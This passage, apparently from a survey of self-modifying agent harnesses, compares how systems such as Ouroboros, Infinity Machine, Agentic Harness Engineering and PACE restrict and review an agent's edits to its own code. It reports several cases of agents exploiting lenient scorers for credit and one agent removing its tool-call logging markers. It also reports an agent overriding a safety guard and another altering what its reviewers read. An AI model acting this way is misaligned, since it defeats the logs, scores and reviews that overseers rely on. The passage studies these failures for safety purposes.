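The coverage argument is convincing against vocabularies that contain only text edits, the only kind in Cai and colleagues' comparison. It doesn't apply to typed edits in general, because a typed edit can also change what code does. The refund agent's retry limit is a typed setting that alters control flow, and HarnessX declares types for the points where new code may run.

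MOSS's own repair illustrates this. The assistant often bundled several lookups into one shell command and then lost track of which result belonged to which ticket. The repair added 177 lines and removed one, across three files. One part attaches a hint to a tool's result when the result covers several items, and another blocks the bundled command before it runs. Both changes fit slots that HarnessX already declares, since its processors can alter a tool's result or stop a call. The hint is text, so it works only if the model follows it. The experiment didn't test a version limited to text edits, so a prompt telling the assistant to look up one ticket at a time might have worked too.

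Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, provide better evidence on where useful edits occur. (The survey that supplied HarnessFix's seven layers is a separate work with a similar name.) Their editor, which could change any part of a coding agent's harness, improved the agent. They then installed each evolved part separately in the original agent. On 89 command-line tasks, the new tools alone raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points and new code around the agent's main loop raised it by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. This pattern fits the case for code, but the largest gain, 5.6 points, came from the agent's long-term memory, a text file with 12 lessons. Each difference amounts to only two to five tasks, so the results can't establish a ranking.

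A broader form of the coverage argument does apply to typed vocabularies, because any closed list can omit a needed repair, as ANNEAL's did. Engineers can extend the list only after they notice the gap, and the continuing failure lowers task success in the meantime. For safety, however, the wider range of free-form editing is a drawback, because an editor that can write any program can also produce every unsafe configuration that a typed list would exclude. An editor may also make little use of its extra freedom, as when AutoSaddler's unrestricted editor mostly reworded text.

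### Ouroboros: reviewed changes and protected governance files

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and core code and then runs on the result. Its owner chooses how much it may change:

- **Light** mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code.
- **Advanced** mode allows ordinary edits but protects governance files, which include a written constitution that reviewers apply to every change.
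- **Pro** mode also allows edits to protected files, subject to review.

Before a change takes effect, software runs basic checks and computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the exact text of the change. A panel of language models then reviews the change, and the software computes the fingerprint again. If the text has changed since the first fingerprint, the software cancels the edit. A panel with too few reviewers cannot approve anything. The owner can also have another model examine the change against the whole codebase, or skip this step to reduce how much text the models read.

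Some controls lie outside the agent. A supervisor program handles the owner's stop command before the agent receives it, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise its spending limit. Razzhigaev and colleagues also treat a change of language model as an audited configuration change, because a new model may refuse different requests or be easier to mislead.

The main evidence comes from Hope, a copy of the agent that dealt with about 3,600 people over 161 days while editing itself. By 6 August 2026 it had accumulated 1,085 changes to its own code, or about seven a day. Reviewers had blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, so the review has an effect. But the figure does not distinguish dangerous edits from ordinary bugs, and nobody reports how many blocked edits were sound or how many approved ones were harmful. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind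 spots, since both are language models. In PROCTOR, a reviewing model approved all six patches that later lowered the pass rate.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also report that the agent did not resist shutdown in any recorded episode. This is directly relevant to safety, but it concerns only one agent, and they don't say how often anyone tried to shut it down.

The agent can edit parts of the review system, because the system's code sits in the repository that the agent edits. In one accepted change, a self-review was failing because the material had grown too long for the reviewing model, and the agent fixed it by altering how software selects the code that the model reads. The repair was reasonable, but it changed what a later reviewer would see, so parts of Ouroboros's review are not strictly enforced.

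Restoring an earlier version requires no new review because, unlike undoing a single edit, it returns the agent to a version that has already passed review.

Ouroboros also scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as its model. Self-editing was off during this test, and Razzhigaev and colleagues don't compare the agent with an earlier version of itself. The score shows that the harness is good at these tasks, but not how much self-modification contributed.

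### The Infinity Machine: a kernel the agent cannot edit

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) draws a sharper boundary around a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check. The agent's prompts, tools, skills, lessons and procedure for proposing edits form an editable "genome". The scoring programs, acceptance check, budget and version history form a "kernel" that the agent cannot write to. The kernel also records tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's account. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lacked this separation, one agent removed the markers that recorded its tool calls.

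A change to the genome must pass several checks:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Location | The edit changes only genome files, and every kernel file stays identical |
| Size | It changes at most 12 files |
| Performance | Neither the score on tasks used for development nor the score on held-out tasks falls by more than 0.03 |
| Cost | The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run |
| Unusual gain | A gain above 0.3 waits for a person to review it |

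The location check is an enforced restriction in the strict sense, because a program can apply it without understanding the edit. The hold on large gains is useful because a large gain may come from a faulty score, as it did with PROCTOR's keyword boilerplate. It would also delay some real improvements. This rule would have sent MOSS's average gain of 0.36 to a person for review.

These checks are almost untested, because the system has graded only one change of its own. That change added four lessons from earlier runs, such as a reminder not to repeat failed searches. It raised the development score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. The cost limit worked as designed, but the edit did not touch the kernel or produce a large gain, so it did not test the two safeguards most relevant to safety.

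If Ganesan measures gains on these average scores, the hold on large gains could not have been triggered in this experiment. The scale ends at 1, so an agent that already scores 0.927 and 1.000 can gain at most 0.073. To be useful, the hold needs harder tasks or a threshold that depends on how much room is left for improvement.

The Infinity Machine improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information, but the original genome produced all of the improvements. Ganesan says that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on such problems, and that several results depended on changes he made to the harness by hand.

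The research runs also show that an evaluator protected from tampering can still reward the wrong thing, so someone has to check its scoring. In four cases, agents exploited lenient scoring programs to get credit for bad solutions. According to Ganesan, the best defence was to use scores that the agents could not see and to test the scoring programs on known good and bad answers. In another run, an agent had to find a shorter sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent that set up the task reversed the scoring range, so a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364, while a worse one with 186 scored 1. Three checks missed the error, but it did not affect the outcome because no better network was found.

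### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits that come with predictions

Lin and colleagues protect the evaluator, the logs and the model's settings, and require every edit to come with a prediction. The editor must state the evidence of failure, the presumed cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. Software compares the predictions with the results of the next round and reverts edits that don't work as predicted.

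In one round, the editor found that the agent sometimes completed a task and then deleted its own results while tidying up. It wrote a guard that blocks such deletions once the work has passed a final check, and predicted that this would fix four tasks. Three then succeeded and the fourth partly recovered. But the editor had also added an instruction about the same mistake to the agent's prompt and predicted the same four fixes, so the results can't separate the effects of the two edits. After the agent overrode the guard on one task, the editor removed the option to override it in such cases, which again suggests that a firm block works better than a warning.

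Over nine rounds, the predictions were much better for repairs than for damage.

| What the editor predicted | Predictions that came true | Same measure for random predictions | Actual changes it had predicted | Same measure for random predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed task would succeed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| A successful task would fail | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The editor listed 43 possible regressions. Five of them occurred, as did 40 others it had not listed. A reviewer who reads the predictions learns a fair amount about what an edit is for, but very little about what it will break. The predictions also cover only benchmark tasks, so they would miss a weakened permission that no task tests.

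The agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on the 89 command-line tasks that had also guided the editing. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the editing, the rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500. Lin and colleagues don't compare the system with a version that makes no predictions, so it's unknown how much the predictions contributed to these gains. They also say the system lacks a complete set of safeguards, particularly against misuse.

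### PACE: templates for prompts and checks for code

PACE, Amazon's system for small language models, combines templated prompt edits with free-form code edits in Python. The prompt template has fields for the agent's role, its requirements, the response format and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For code edits, software protects the two model-calling functions, checks the syntax, bans commands that would interfere with timing or logs, and compares the old and new versions on a sample of questions.

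Ling and colleagues tracked 306 code edits that two small models proposed on four benchmarks. Of these, 35 could not run. The comparison rejected another 84, of which 80 had brought no improvement or made the agent worse, and accepted 187. The count doesn't show how many of the accepted edits were harmful in ways that the sample missed.

The next table shows task success for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

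| Version | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 81.8% | 69.7% |
| Prompt edits only | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| Code edits only | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| PACE | 88.9% | 76.1% |
| PACE without the comparison test | 88.3% | 72.3% |

PACE did better than either kind of edit alone, which supports the claim that prompts can't fix everything. However, the code it wrote calls the model several times and votes on the answers or repairs them. The resulting agents used about 3.6 times as many tokens per question as the original on MMLU and 5.1 times as many on IFEval, so part of the gain probably comes from extra computation.

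Removing the comparison test made little difference on MMLU but lowered the IFEval score by 3.8 points, or about five of the 141 prompts. The test may be quite weak. It uses 12 questions according to the paper's appendix, but samples of varying size according to the main text. With 12 questions, one more correct answer counts as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, so the test would accept the same edits whether it required a gain of 2 points or 5. Ling and colleagues report different IFEval scores for these two settings (76.1% and 75.2%), but the difference would then be due to chance.

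The result most relevant to safety comes from customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Prompt edits left the agent with 11 failed tasks that involved faulty tool calls, and a single code edit reduced this to four. Among other things, the new code checks an order's status before taking an irreversible action. An edit from a limited prompt vocabulary could have added an instruction to make this check, but code can ensure that it happens. A later code edit could also remove the check, unless engineers added it to the protected functions.

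### What a reviewer has to read

These designs leave very different amounts of work for a person who wants to know what an edit does.

| Design | What software can establish | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent's typed settings | The setting, its permitted values and its preconditions | Whether a one-line change is wise |
| PACE, prompt edits | Only the listed fields changed | How new wording will affect the model |
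| PACE, code edits | The protected functions are intact, and the score rose on a sample | What a new function does |
| MOSS | The new version runs, and models have rated its replayed tasks | A plan and a code change, 178 lines in the published case |
| Ouroboros | The text that reviewers approved is the text that takes effect | Each code change, at about seven a day |
| Infinity Machine | The kernel is intact, and scores and cost are within limits | Changes to as many as 12 files |
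| Agentic Harness Engineering | Which predicted repairs happened | A code change and its stated purpose |

Reviewing a change takes more work than its length suggests, because the reviewer must also know how the new code interacts with the existing code, which in Hope is about 176,000 lines. With a closed vocabulary, engineers do most of this work once, when they decide which operations to allow. Limits on the result can also make it unnecessary to read the editor's program, but so far only for weight changes. The full logs that Meta-Harness gives its editor could also help a reviewer.

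People may read few of these edits. MOSS asks for consent from the assistant's user, who may not be a programmer and who learns about the change through the assistant. Ouroboros leaves routine reviews to language models, and the Infinity Machine requires a person only when a gain is unusually large. In these systems, the protected boundary matters more than the review because it applies even when nobody reads the edit.

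But a boundary protects only what engineers put behind it. If the refund agent's verification switch were in editable code, an editor could remove it while leaving the evaluator, budget and stop command intact. An engineer could instead put the payment call, the ledger check and the retry limit behind the boundary and allow only typed edits there, with the preconditions that prevent double payments. The editor could then freely rewrite the rest of the agent, including how it reads tickets and summarises orders. The guarantee against double payments would hold as long as every payment went through the protected code, and a reviewer could check that once instead of after every edit.
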